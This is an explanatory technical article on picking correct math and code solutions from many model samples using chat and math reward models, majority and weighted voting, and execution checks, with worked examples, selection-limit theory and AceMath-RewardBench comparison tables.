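# Picking correct math and code solutions with chat reward models, majority voting and execution checks

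## How one solution is chosen from many samples

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same question always gets the same reply. Sampling at a positive temperature means picking the token at random, with odds based on the probabilities. A higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely to be picked. Replies to the same question then vary, and a model that usually fails on a hard problem may solve it in a few of them.

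Repeated sampling uses this variation by drawing N solutions to one problem from the same model (the policy model) and keeping one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem. They split the method's success into coverage (whether any sample is correct) and precision (whether the correct samples can be identified).

Researchers compare four methods of choosing a solution. A chat reward model is a language model trained, mainly on preferences between general assistant replies, to give one score to a prompt and reply. A majority vote ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. A math reward model also gives a score, but it learns from solutions labeled for correctness. An oracle uses the reference answer or a program's hidden tests, which nobody has in real use. Past some number of samples, the choices of chat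 reward models tend to stop improving and sometimes get worse, even as the number of correct solutions in the sample grows. One possible explanation is that these models are blind to correctness, but that can mean several different things.

### Eight solutions to one problem

In this made-up example, a policy model writes eight solutions to a math problem and a reward model scores them. The problem is: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, drops 7 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 5. How many bags does she fill?" The correct answer is 13, because 72 − 7 = 65 rolls are left and 65 ÷ 5 = 13.

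| Solution | Reasoning | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | omits the dropped rolls | 14 | 0.30 |
| 2 | correct | 13 | 0.70 |
| 3 | omits the dropped rolls | 14 | 0.40 |
| 4 | takes 6 × 12 to be 62 | 11 | 0.90 |
| 5 | correct | 13 | 0.60 |
| 6 | omits the dropped rolls | 14 | 0.35 |
| 7 | correct | 13 | 0.65 |
| 8 | omits the dropped rolls | 14 | 0.45 |

Best-of-N keeps the solution with the highest score. Here that is solution 4, and the answer it returns, 11, is wrong.

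The majority vote returns the answer $a$ that maximises $\sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, the number of solutions whose final answer is $a$. The method comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and rests on the intuition that incorrect reasoning leads to many different answers, while correct reasoning leads to the same one. Here the vote returns 14, which is also wrong, because four solutions make the same omission.

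A weighted vote adds up the scores of the solutions that give each answer. The totals are 1.95 for 13, 1.50 for 14 and 0.90 for 11, so it returns 13, the correct answer. The oracle compares each answer with the reference and accepts solution 2, 5 or 7.

The weighted vote's success here is weak evidence for the method because it depends on where the scores' zero point is. If we add 1 to every score, best-of-N still picks solution 4, but the weighted totals become 5.50 for 14 and 4.95 for 13, so the weighted vote now picks the wrong answer too. This matters because reward models have no natural zero point, due to how people train them.

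### Where a chat reward model's score comes from

The raw material is a set of preference pairs, each a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$. For InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, labelers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, and every ranking yields many pairs. The usual training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference:

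$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the pairs, which raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which a small linear layer reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs a single number. That number has to combine whatever the network has computed about arithmetic, clarity, tone and length.

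The formula uses only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt has no effect. A score of 0.9 on one problem and 0.7 on another therefore need not mean that the first solution is better. The InstructGPT team had to set the offset afterwards by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Many replies then have negative scores, and a vote weighted by raw scores would penalise an answer for each additional negative-scoring solution that reached it. Scales also differ between models. *reward-lens* (2026) reports typical gaps between paired replies of 4 to 10 units for one Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. A description of a weighted vote is therefore incomplete unless it states how scores are converted to weights.

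The label in a preference pair also doesn't record why the labeler preferred one solution. The labeler may have chosen it because it was correct or because it was easier to follow. The reward model's score therefore reflects correctness only as much as correctness influenced the labelers' choices.

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including correctness and verbosity, and combines them into one score with weights that depend on the prompt. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a plain Bradley-Terry model trained on a small, heavily filtered set of about 80,000 pairs, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced a successor series. The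 reward model in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) was trained on up to 2.4 million pairs, with a different system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the text) for each domain. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRM, a "generalizable reward model" that keeps the part of the network that generates text and trains it alongside the reward layer, so that learning preferences does less damage to what the network already represents.

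The name "chat" is slightly misleading for these models because their training data also includes mathematics. The InternLM2 pairs include mathematics and coding. ArmoRM's weighting layer was trained partly on 80,000 pairs derived from step-by-step labels on mathematics. In the Skywork set, 29,657 of the 81,973 pairs (36%) are mathematics.

ArmoRM labelled the Skywork math pairs, which come from Magpie, a collection of synthetic prompts and replies. It scored five replies to each prompt, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen reply and the lowest-scoring one the rejected reply. No step checked the final answer, so a wrong solution that got ArmoRM's top score would enter the training set as the good example. Liu and colleagues noticed that replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model often scored above replies from 70-billion-parameter ones. They suspected a bias and manually subtracted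 0.1 from the smaller model's scores, but this only affected which pairs entered the set and didn't change the chosen reply within each pair. The mix also has 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset whose rejected replies look well formed but contain specific errors, and those pairs should teach a model something about mistakes.

### Labels from checked answers and checked steps

Unlike a chat reward model, a math reward model is trained to judge whether a solution is correct. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) called such models verifiers and used them to select the highest-ranked of many samples. *V-STaR* (2024) describes the training procedure, which is to sample k solutions to each training problem, mark each one right or wrong, and train the verifier to predict the mark. A verifier trained this way is an outcome reward model. Its output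 estimates the probability that a solution is correct, so a score of 0.9 is supposed to mean the same thing on every problem.

Labeling each reply 1 or 0 works less well for preference data. When Liu and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry loss with one that labels every chosen reply 1 and every rejected reply 0, the average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, fell from 93.8 to 87.6, the lowest of the eight losses they tried. They left the reason open, but a plausible one is that a rejected reply may be good and only worse than the chosen one, whereas a wrong answer is wrong regardless of what it is compared with.

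Answer labels can mark a solution correct even when its reasoning is wrong. For example, one solution miscalculates 6 × 12 as 74 and ends up with 67 rolls to pack, but it still gets the correct answer of 13 full bags, so it passes the answer check. Such cases are called false positives. Process reward models are meant to address this problem by using a label for every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step labels gave better selection from 500 samples than answer labels at every amount of training data tested, but cautions that false positives probably matter less outside its dataset, MATH.

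Math-Shepherd offers a cheaper substitute for step labels from people, which are expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) summarises the method: a model writes N continuations from a partial solution, and the latest step's label is the fraction of them that reach the reference answer. If 6 of 8 continuations from "6 × 12 = 72" reach 13, the step gets 0.75. The label measures how promising the step is for the model that continues it, so a valid step can get a low label if it leads somewhere difficult.

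### Coverage and the selection gap

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of N samples is correct. The other name for it is pass@N. The naive way to measure pass@k is to draw k solutions per problem and look, but the result swings a lot from one draw to the next. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gave the estimator that is now standard. Draw a larger number n of solutions (200 in that paper, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute

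$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k solutions that contain only wrong ones, which makes the estimate unbiased. For the baker, n is 8 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 0.643 and pass@4 is 0.929. From k = 6 onwards it is exactly 1, because there are only five wrong solutions to draw.

The selection gap is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, minus the selection method's accuracy on the same samples. An oracle has a gap of zero by definition, and no other method can do better. *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin et al., 2025) sampled 64 solutions from the reasoning model QwQ-32B for each of 256 competition problems. At least one sample had the right answer on 85.2% of the problems, while the majority vote was right on 68.4%, a gap of 16.8 points. Coverage counts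 lucky guesses as correct and is affected by any flaws in the reference answers or tests, so the gap is an upper bound on what better selection could recover.

### Votes need answers that match

Majority voting counts equal answers, and its original formulation assumes that the answers come from a fixed set, which is mostly true in mathematics. A short routine can extract the final answer from each solution, though it must treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. For some tournament problems, Toshniwal and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer was right.

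Majority voting on the text of programs rarely works. Two correct functions for sorting a list may have hardly a line in common, so eight programs will typically produce an eight-way tie. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* had already rejected comparing programs with a reference text for a similar reason, since no text match can cover all the programs that do the same job. One can run the candidates on shared inputs and compare the outputs, but that method relies on execution. For free-form code, the practical choice is therefore between a reward model and some way of running the program.

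### What "blind to correctness" could mean

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N using two score distributions. For a given problem and policy model, the scores of correct solutions follow one distribution and the scores of incorrect solutions follow another. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest score among the correct samples is higher than the highest among the incorrect ones.

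Suppose the two distributions are identical. The score then carries no signal, and this is correctness blindness in the strict sense. Picking the top score is no better than picking at random, so accuracy equals pass@1 for every N. The curve is flat. It follows that a chooser whose accuracy rises at first is not strictly blind, and neither is one whose accuracy drops below that of a single sample. A score has to depend on correctness somehow in order to do worse than chance. (Pairwise accuracy, the rate at which a correct solution outscores an incorrect one, is 50% under strict blindness, but 50% doesn't prove blindness. Correct solutions could all score in the middle, with half the wrong ones above them and half below.)

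A reward model gives a weak signal when its score distributions for correct and incorrect answers differ but overlap. Rakhsha and colleagues give an example from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a mathematics question that the policy model Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly 30% of the time. Selecting among its answers with the reward model ArmoRM raises the success rate well above 30%, but the rate stays below 80% even with many samples. ArmoRM's score therefore carries information about correctness on that question, but not enough to pick a correct answer reliably.

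The remaining possibility is a tail failure, in which the score ranks most pairs correctly but misranks solutions among the highest scores. In the baker's table, which is an example of this, the correct solution scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, a pairwise accuracy of 80%. Best-of-3 on a random three of the eight solutions is right 55% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a single random pick. Best-of-8 is never right, because it always includes solution 4, which is incorrect and has the highest score.

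The quantity to watch in that case is the tail ratio, which is the chance that a wrong solution scores above some high threshold divided by the chance that a correct one does. In the table, one of the five wrong solutions and all three correct ones score above 0.5, so the ratio at that threshold is 0.2, which looks excellent. At 0.8, one of the five wrong solutions still scores above the threshold but none of the correct ones do, so the ratio's denominator is zero. The InternLM2 developers paid annotators to compare replies from their most recent models, partly to make the reward model more reliable where its scores are high.

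## Why more samples can make an imperfect score choose worse

Suppose a policy model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt. The oracle fails only if all N attempts are wrong, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. A majority vote converges to the model's most common answer as N grows, because each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. If that answer is wrong, the vote ends up wrong every time, however many correct solutions are in the sample.

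Best-of-N can end up anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the tail ratio.

### The limit of best-of-N

Take some high score t. Let $T_c(t)$ be the probability that a correct solution scores above t and $T_w(t)$ the same probability for a wrong solution, so that the tail ratio at t is $L(t) = T_w(t)/T_c(t)$. A random sample is both correct and above t with probability $p\,T_c(t)$, and both wrong and above t with probability $(1-p)\,T_w(t)$. The share of correct solutions among all samples above t is therefore

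$$\frac{p\,T_c(t)}{p\,T_c(t)+(1-p)\,T_w(t)}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,L(t)}$$

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring sample, which typically comes from about the top 1/N of the score distribution, or the top 1% for N = 100 and the top 0.01% for N = 10,000. Drawing more samples therefore raises t. If L(t) settles at a constant L as t rises, the success rate of best-of-N tends to $p/(p+(1-p)L)$. For p = 0.4, this limit is 100% when L = 0, 87% when L = 0.1, 40% when L = 1 (no better than a single sample) and 18% when L = 3.

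Rakhsha and colleagues prove this limit in an appendix, using a constant c, the inverse of L. Their theorem has three cases, depending on the highest score each kind of solution can reach. The success rate goes to 0 if some wrong solutions can score higher than any correct one, however rare those wrong solutions are, and to 1 if some correct solutions can score higher than any wrong one. The formula with L covers the remaining case, where both kinds have the same upper limit, which may be infinite. It requires both cumulative score distributions to be continuous and strictly increasing, and L(t) to have a limit.

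If the curve in their ArmoRM example (p = 0.3) has levelled off just under 80%, L is a little above 0.1.

The formula also helps interpret a curve that rises and then falls. If L(t) is 0.05 among fairly high scores and 0.5 among the very highest, then for p = 0.4 the success rate rises towards 93% and then falls to 57% as more samples are drawn, which is still well above 40%. A decline from the peak therefore shows only that L(t) rises among the top scores, but if the rate falls below p, wrong solutions are more likely than correct ones to reach those scores.

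### Equal pairwise accuracy, different limits

Pairwise accuracy determines how well best-of-2 does for a given p, the probability that a sample is correct. If a is the pairwise accuracy, best-of-2 picks a correct solution with probability $p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$, since either both samples are correct or only one is and the reward model must score it higher. For larger N, reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can perform very differently.

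Rakhsha and colleagues analyze a score that equals 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, plus exponential noise with mean β. An exponential tail shrinks by the same factor with each unit increase in score, so the extra 1 point gives correct solutions the same relative advantage at any high score, and L is $e^{-1/\beta}$. With β = 1, L is 0.37 and pairwise accuracy is 82%. If p = 0.4, best-of-N accuracy levels off at 64% as N grows.

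If the noise is normal (bell-curve) instead of exponential, adjusted to keep pairwise accuracy at 82%, a head start of 1 matters more at higher scores because normal tails thin out faster and faster. L is then 0, and the success rate tends to 100%. Cauchy noise has very heavy tails, so huge errors are common enough that a head start of 1 makes no difference among the top scores. In that case L is 1, and the success rate goes back to 40%.

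All three scores have a success rate of 55% at N = 2. The Cauchy score helps distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when scores are ordinary but not when they are extreme, so an experimenter who looked only at very large N could wrongly conclude that it carries no information about correctness.

### One bad solution in a hundred

Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a problem are correct. Another 59% are wrong and score below every correct one. The last 1% are wrong but score above all the others. A correct solution outscores 59 of every 60 wrong ones, so pairwise accuracy is 98.3%.

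Best-of-N succeeds if the sample has none of the 1% and at least one correct solution. The probability of that is $0.99^N - 0.59^N$: the chance of avoiding the 1% entirely, minus the chance that every solution is an ordinary wrong one. The table compares it with the oracle and with a majority vote, which depends on whether the wrong solutions agree with each other. (Ties in the vote go to a random one of the leading answers.)

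| N | Oracle | Best-of-N | Vote, wrong answers all different | Vote, wrong answers all the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.611 | 0.352 |
| 8 | 0.983 | 0.908 | 0.905 | 0.290 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.128 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.366 | 1.000 | 0.022 |

Best-of-N does best at N = 8, where it nearly matches the oracle. From N = 92 onwards, it does worse than a single random sample. The theorem's limit is 0 here because the rare wrong solutions can score higher than any correct solution.

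Making the bad solutions ten times rarer (0.1% of samples) moves the best N only from 8 to 12. But it delays the collapse, and best-of-N stays above 40% until N reaches 916. A reward model that gives top scores to fewer bad solutions can therefore look safe in an experiment that stops at a few hundred samples.

A weighted vote can succeed here even when best-of-N and the plain vote both fail. Suppose ordinary wrong solutions score 0.2, correct ones 0.6 and the rare wrong ones 0.9, and all the wrong solutions give the same answer. Per sample, the correct answer collects 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average, while the wrong answer collects 0.59 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.127. The rare solutions score high, but they are too few to add much to the sum. As with the baker's problem, though, the result depends on where the scores' zero point is set.

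### Reward over-optimization

Best-of-N keeps the highest-scoring of N solutions, so the average score of the solution it keeps never falls as N grows. The quality of that solution, however, may rise for a while and then fall, because choosing the highest score favours solutions that the reward model overrates, and larger samples tend to contain larger errors. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, or reward hacking, though it requires no intent from the policy model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows the pattern on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward model called OASST.

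Their theory measures a reward model $\hat r$ by its average squared error against the true reward $r^*$, over samples y from the policy model:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\big]$$

It measures a chooser by its regret, the gap in true reward between its choice and that of some better policy. If the true reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and the better policy is always correct, regret is simply the probability of failure. One of their theorems then bounds it, up to a constant factor, by

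$$e^{-pN} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

once N is at least 1/p. The first term is close to the oracle's chance of failure and falls quickly. The second grows without limit and is the price of trusting an imperfect score. Huang and colleagues state the bound in terms of how much more likely the better policy is to produce any given reply than the policy model is. For a policy that returns random correct solutions, that factor is 1/p. When the better policy relies on replies that the policy model almost never writes, the factor can be enormous, and their more general theorem has a first term that falls only in proportion to 1/N (apart from a logarithmic factor).

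Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which the regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the second term isn't just an artefact of a loose proof. They point out that in practice it may be impossible to know at what N the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

In the 1% example, suppose ordinary wrong solutions score 0, correct ones just under 1 and the rare wrong ones 1. Nearly all the error then comes from the 1%, and ε² is about 0.01, so the reward model looks very accurate. But the second term reaches 1 at N = 100, where the bound guarantees nothing and the actual probability of failure is 0.63. At N = 8, the second term is 0.28 and the actual probability is 0.09. The bound is therefore pessimistic for this problem, but it correctly predicts more failures at the larger N.

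### What a majority vote converges to, and how fast

Majority voting doesn't use scores, so it can't over-optimize them, but its accuracy still has a limit. *Inference Scaling Laws* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that its accuracy on a dataset converges to the share of problems for which the correct answer is the model's most probable one. An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. The expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast in N. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length, which are harmless assumptions in practice.

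Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. On a problem where the model's most common answer is wrong but it sometimes finds the right one, the vote's success rate falls to 0 while coverage rises to 1 as the number of samples grows. The last column of the table above shows this.

A correct answer doesn't need more than half of the votes to win. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 solutions by a small Llama model to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They estimated that voting could solve at most 45% of the problems, although the model answered only 20% of them correctly more than half the time. On the other problems that voting solves, the wrong votes are split among enough different answers that the correct one gets the most votes.

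The number of samples a majority vote needs depends mostly on the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers. If these are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $d = p_1 - p_2$, the leader's average margin after $N$ samples is $Nd$ votes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N(p_1+p_2-d^2)}$. The average margin exceeds two standard deviations once $N$ passes $4(p_1+p_2-d^2)/d^2$. That takes about 19 samples if the probabilities are 40% and 10%, and about 1,200 if they are 40% and 35%.

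Bay and Yearick offer a simpler rule, that voting stops improving once the number of samples reaches around the effective number of answers, which is $1/\sum_a p_a^2$ for answers with probabilities $p_a$. The rule is unreliable when the top answers are almost equally likely. Two answers with probabilities of 51% and 49% give an effective number of about 2, but identifying the more likely one takes roughly 10,000 samples. Accuracy from voting still levels off early because most benchmarks have few problems with such close answers.

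A second theorem by Wu and colleagues shows that the weighted vote converges to the answer with the highest product of probability and average score. The weighted vote can still have a lower limit than the plain vote when the reward model gives correct solutions higher scores on average, although Wu and colleagues say informally that its limit is higher under that condition. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and an average score of 0.6, one wrong answer has 35% and 0.9, and another has 25% and 0.1. Wrong solutions average 0.57, so the reward model meets the condition. The plain vote picks the correct answer, but the weighted vote picks the first wrong one, because its product is 0.315 and the correct answer's is 0.24.

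Weighting votes by reward model scores can lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Rakhsha and colleagues got 76.2% with a plain vote over 128 samples, but 54.9% when they weighted the votes with scores from the reward model GRM. One possible cause is that the zero point of such scores is arbitrary.

Bay and Yearick note that best-of-N accuracy would equal coverage with a perfect verifier and would fall to the modal ceiling with a score that only tracked how common an answer is. They place real reward models between the two. The 1% example shows that a reward model can also do worse than both. If the wrong answers in that example all differ, coverage and majority-vote accuracy both reach 1 as N grows, while best-of-N accuracy goes to 0.

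### Limiting the damage from rare high scores

An average squared error of ε² still allows large errors on rare answers. An answer that makes up a share α of the samples contributes at least α times its squared error to the average, so its squared error can be at most ε²/α. With ε² = 0.01, the score can be off by at most about 0.18 for an answer that appears 30% of the time, but by as much as 1, the whole range, for an answer that appears 1% of the time.

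Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) build a method on this fact in *Best-of-Majority*. It discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold, then keeps the highest-scoring answer among the rest. They prove that with a threshold of three quarters of p and enough samples, the regret is at most the score's error on the correct answer plus a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/p}$ (up to logarithmic factors). Neither part grows with N. They also prove that no method can do better in the worst case.

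In the 1% example, the threshold would be 0.3. This removes the rare high-scoring answers, provided they differ from the common ones, and the correct answer is then selected.

Di and colleagues prove matching negative results for the two older methods. For best-of-N, they recover the $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ growth. For the plain vote, they show that whenever p is at most 1/3, regret stays above a fixed constant on some problems, even with a perfect reward model available, because several wrong answers are each more common than the correct one. A similar result holds for weighted votes, but it applies less well to mathematics. If every wrong solution had a reward of exactly 0 and weights were proportional to reward, wrong answers would get no weight. The hard cases for such weights must therefore involve answers of intermediate quality.

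The threshold depends on p, which nobody knows in advance, so Di and colleagues set the threshold by hand. With 500 samples per problem on MATH-500 and a math reward model, filtering raised accuracy from 83.6% for best-of-N to 87.4% at the best threshold they tried. The plain vote reached 86.4% without a reward model, which is most of the improvement over best-of-N. The filter also needs answers that repeat, so it doesn't work on the text of programs.

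Huang and colleagues propose a method that works on free-form text because it doesn't count answers. It computes a cutoff from the scores of N samples, then goes through N fresh samples and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A parameter β sets how greedy the method is. A small β puts the cutoff near the highest score, and raising β lowers the cutoff, which gives many high-scoring samples a similar chance of being accepted.

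In the 1% example, with scores of 0, 0.99 and 1 and β = 0.2, the cutoff is near 0.5. Correct solutions and rare wrong ones are then almost equally likely to be accepted, and since correct solutions are 40 times as common, the method returns one about 97.5% of the time. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N. The drawback is that the method limits how much the top score counts even when that score is right. A badly chosen β either makes the method favor wrong solutions with high scores again or makes too little use of the reward model's scores.

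When L is neither 0 nor infinite, Best-of-N's choice stays random even with unlimited samples. If its accuracy levels off at 64%, for example, it is still wrong 36% of the time. Rakhsha and colleagues propose Majority-of-the-Bests, which draws random subsets of m solutions from the N available, finds the highest-scoring solution in each subset, and returns the answer that wins most often. Voting over the subsets removes the randomness, so the method reliably returns the correct answer if that answer is the most likely to win in a single subset.

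The method helps in the 1% example as long as m stays small. Best-of-8 is right 91% of the time, so a vote over many subsets of 8 is almost always right. However, one of the paper's rules lets m grow as the square root of N, so m reaches 69 when N is about 4,800. Best-of-69 is right less than half the time, so if the rare high-scoring solutions all gave the same answer, the method would then switch to that answer.

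### From one problem to a benchmark

Benchmark accuracy averages over problems with different values of p and L, which can hide what happens on each problem. For example, if a model solves half of its problems 75% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, its average success rate is 40%. With p = 0.4, the oracle's formula predicts 98% coverage at N = 8, but the actual figure is 67%. Bay and Yearick prove that variation in difficulty always lowers coverage when N is above 1. If the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unsolved problems falls as a power of N instead of exponentially.

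Averaging accuracy over problems makes a best-of-N plateau harder to diagnose, because different patterns of errors can produce the same average. Suppose p is 0.4 for every problem. On half of the problems the reward model ranks every correct solution above every wrong one, and on the other half it has the 1% flaw. As N grows, average accuracy peaks near 95% and then sinks towards 50%, because accuracy on the flawed half falls towards zero. If L were 2/3 for every problem, the average would also end at 50%, but accuracy would be 50% on each problem.

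Rakhsha and colleagues used ArmoRM to score answers from Qwen2.5-3B and estimated the probability that best-of-64 would answer each of 500 MMLU-Pro math questions correctly. The probability was between 10% and 90% for about 175 questions, and below 10% or above 90% for the other 325 or so. Overall accuracy at N = 64 therefore depended largely on how many questions best-of-64 almost always got right.

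### Where real reward models depart from the theory

Independence between samples is the safest of the assumptions. Solutions are independent if the software draws each one separately from the same model with the same settings. Bay and Yearick checked for hidden dependence by comparing five separate runs on the same 500 problems and found a within-problem correlation of about 0.0007. Methods that branch several solutions off a shared beginning would break the assumption.

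The limit as N goes to infinity is more of an idealisation. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum reply length, so any prompt has finitely many possible replies, and one of them (or a few, if they tie) has the highest score. In the literal limit, best-of-N always picks a top-scoring reply, which may be a bizarre text that nobody will ever sample. The formula with L is useful for describing the range that people can reach. A plateau between N = 100 and N = 1,000 suggests that L(t) is roughly constant from the top 1% of scores to the top 0.1%, but it doesn't show how L(t) behaves at higher scores.

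Real scores can also tie, for example when a math reward model gives many solutions a probability that rounds to 1. Ties violate the continuity condition, but the same formula holds if many solutions share the highest possible score and the software picks among them at random. L is then a wrong solution's chance of reaching that score divided by a correct solution's chance.

The regret bounds depend on assumptions that chat reward models are more likely to break. They assume that the score and the true reward share a bounded scale, but Bradley-Terry scores have no such scale. Multiplying all the scores for a prompt by 10 doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, but it can greatly change ε². The bounds also average the error over the policy model's own samples. Reward models usually train on replies from other models, so a small error on the training data doesn't guarantee a small ε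 for a new policy. Di and colleagues also assume a single best response, which suits a math answer but not a program.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model, which may make their bounds conservative. Squared error can also rank two reward models in the wrong order. The score with normal noise and 82% pairwise accuracy has a squared error above 0.1 however one rescales it, yet its best-of-N accuracy tends to 100% as N grows. The score in the 1% example has a squared error of only about 0.01, but its best-of-N accuracy tends to 0.

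## Math comparisons in which every chooser sees the same samples

A best-of-N accuracy from one paper and a majority-vote accuracy from another are hard to compare, because both depend on which solutions the policy model wrote. When every chooser picks from the same samples, coverage is the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from selection.

### AceMath-RewardBench

*AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind, AceMath-RewardBench. (This Nvidia team is not the Skywork-Reward team, whose first author is also named Liu.) Eight language models each wrote eight solutions to every problem, for a total of 64 candidates. The researchers drew eight of the 64 at random, had each chooser pick from those eight, and averaged the accuracy over 100 random seeds.

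The problems come from seven datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school arithmetic problems, MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH competition problems, and Gaokao contains problems from a Chinese college-entrance exam, written in English. OlympiadBench has olympiad problems, while Minerva Math, College Math and MMLU STEM are at college level. All figures are percentages.

| Chooser | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva | Gaokao | Olympiad | College | MMLU STEM | Average |
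|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 96.2 | 83.1 | 41.2 | 68.2 | 42.7 | 45.0 | 78.2 | 65.0 |
| *Chat reward models* | | | | | | | | |
| InternLM2 7B | 95.3 | 79.0 | 36.3 | 67.5 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 75.4 | 62.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 37.7 | 66.6 | 40.1 | 42.6 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 95.6 | 74.2 | 39.1 | 67.2 | 39.1 | 44.6 | 76.5 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 95.9 | 74.9 | 39.4 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 45.5 | 78.2 | 62.8 |
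| *Math reward models* | | | | | | | | |
| Skywork-o1 7B (process) | 96.9 | 86.6 | 41.0 | 72.3 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 74.0 | 66.2 |
| AceMath-RM 7B (outcome) | 96.7 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 73.8 | 46.8 | 46.4 | 80.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM 72B (outcome) | 96.6 | 86.6 | 43.6 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 84.2 | 68.5 |
| AceMath-RM 72B (outcome) | 97.2 | 86.7 | 45.1 | 74.7 | 49.2 | 46.8 | 87.0 | 69.5 |
| Oracle | 98.9 | 91.8 | 56.2 | 82.1 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 77.2 |

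The chat reward models score 2 to 4 points lower than majority voting on average. In 28 single-dataset comparisons, a chat reward model beats the vote only once, by half a point (the larger Skywork model on College Math). The deficit is largest on MATH500, at 4 to 9 points. The three outcome reward models trained on mathematics beat the vote on every dataset, although the best of them still has a selection gap of 7.7 points.

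Neither the size of the reward model nor a shortage of math in the training data explains this. AceMath-RM, with 7 billion parameters, beats a Skywork model almost four times as large by 4.6 points, and the larger InternLM2 model does worse than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues put the share of math in Skywork-Reward's training data at 50%, compared with 36% of pairs in the mix that the Skywork team published. But as described earlier, nobody checked the answers in those pairs.

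### How AceMath-RM learned

AceMath-RM's training data started from about 350,000 problems. Fourteen language models each wrote four solutions to every problem, and a script marked a solution right if its final answer matched GPT-4o-mini's reference answer. GPT-4o-mini isn't always correct, so some of these labels may be wrong.

The script can also mark a correct answer wrong if its format is unusual. To keep such solutions out of the wrong examples, Liu and colleagues scored every solution with an existing math reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. They then sampled right solutions from the 14 with the highest scores and wrong solutions from the 14 with the lowest. Each problem contributed six solutions, balanced between right and wrong. The researchers also added short solutions for 2,000 multiple-choice problems, and solutions by AceMath's own policy models for 30,000 problems, so that the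 reward model would handle those styles.

AceMath's reward model has the same design and Bradley-Terry loss as a chat reward model, with the loss averaged over all pairs of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. Apart from script errors, the winner in each of AceMath's pairs has the reference answer and the loser doesn't, whereas in chat data the winner is the reply the labeler preferred.

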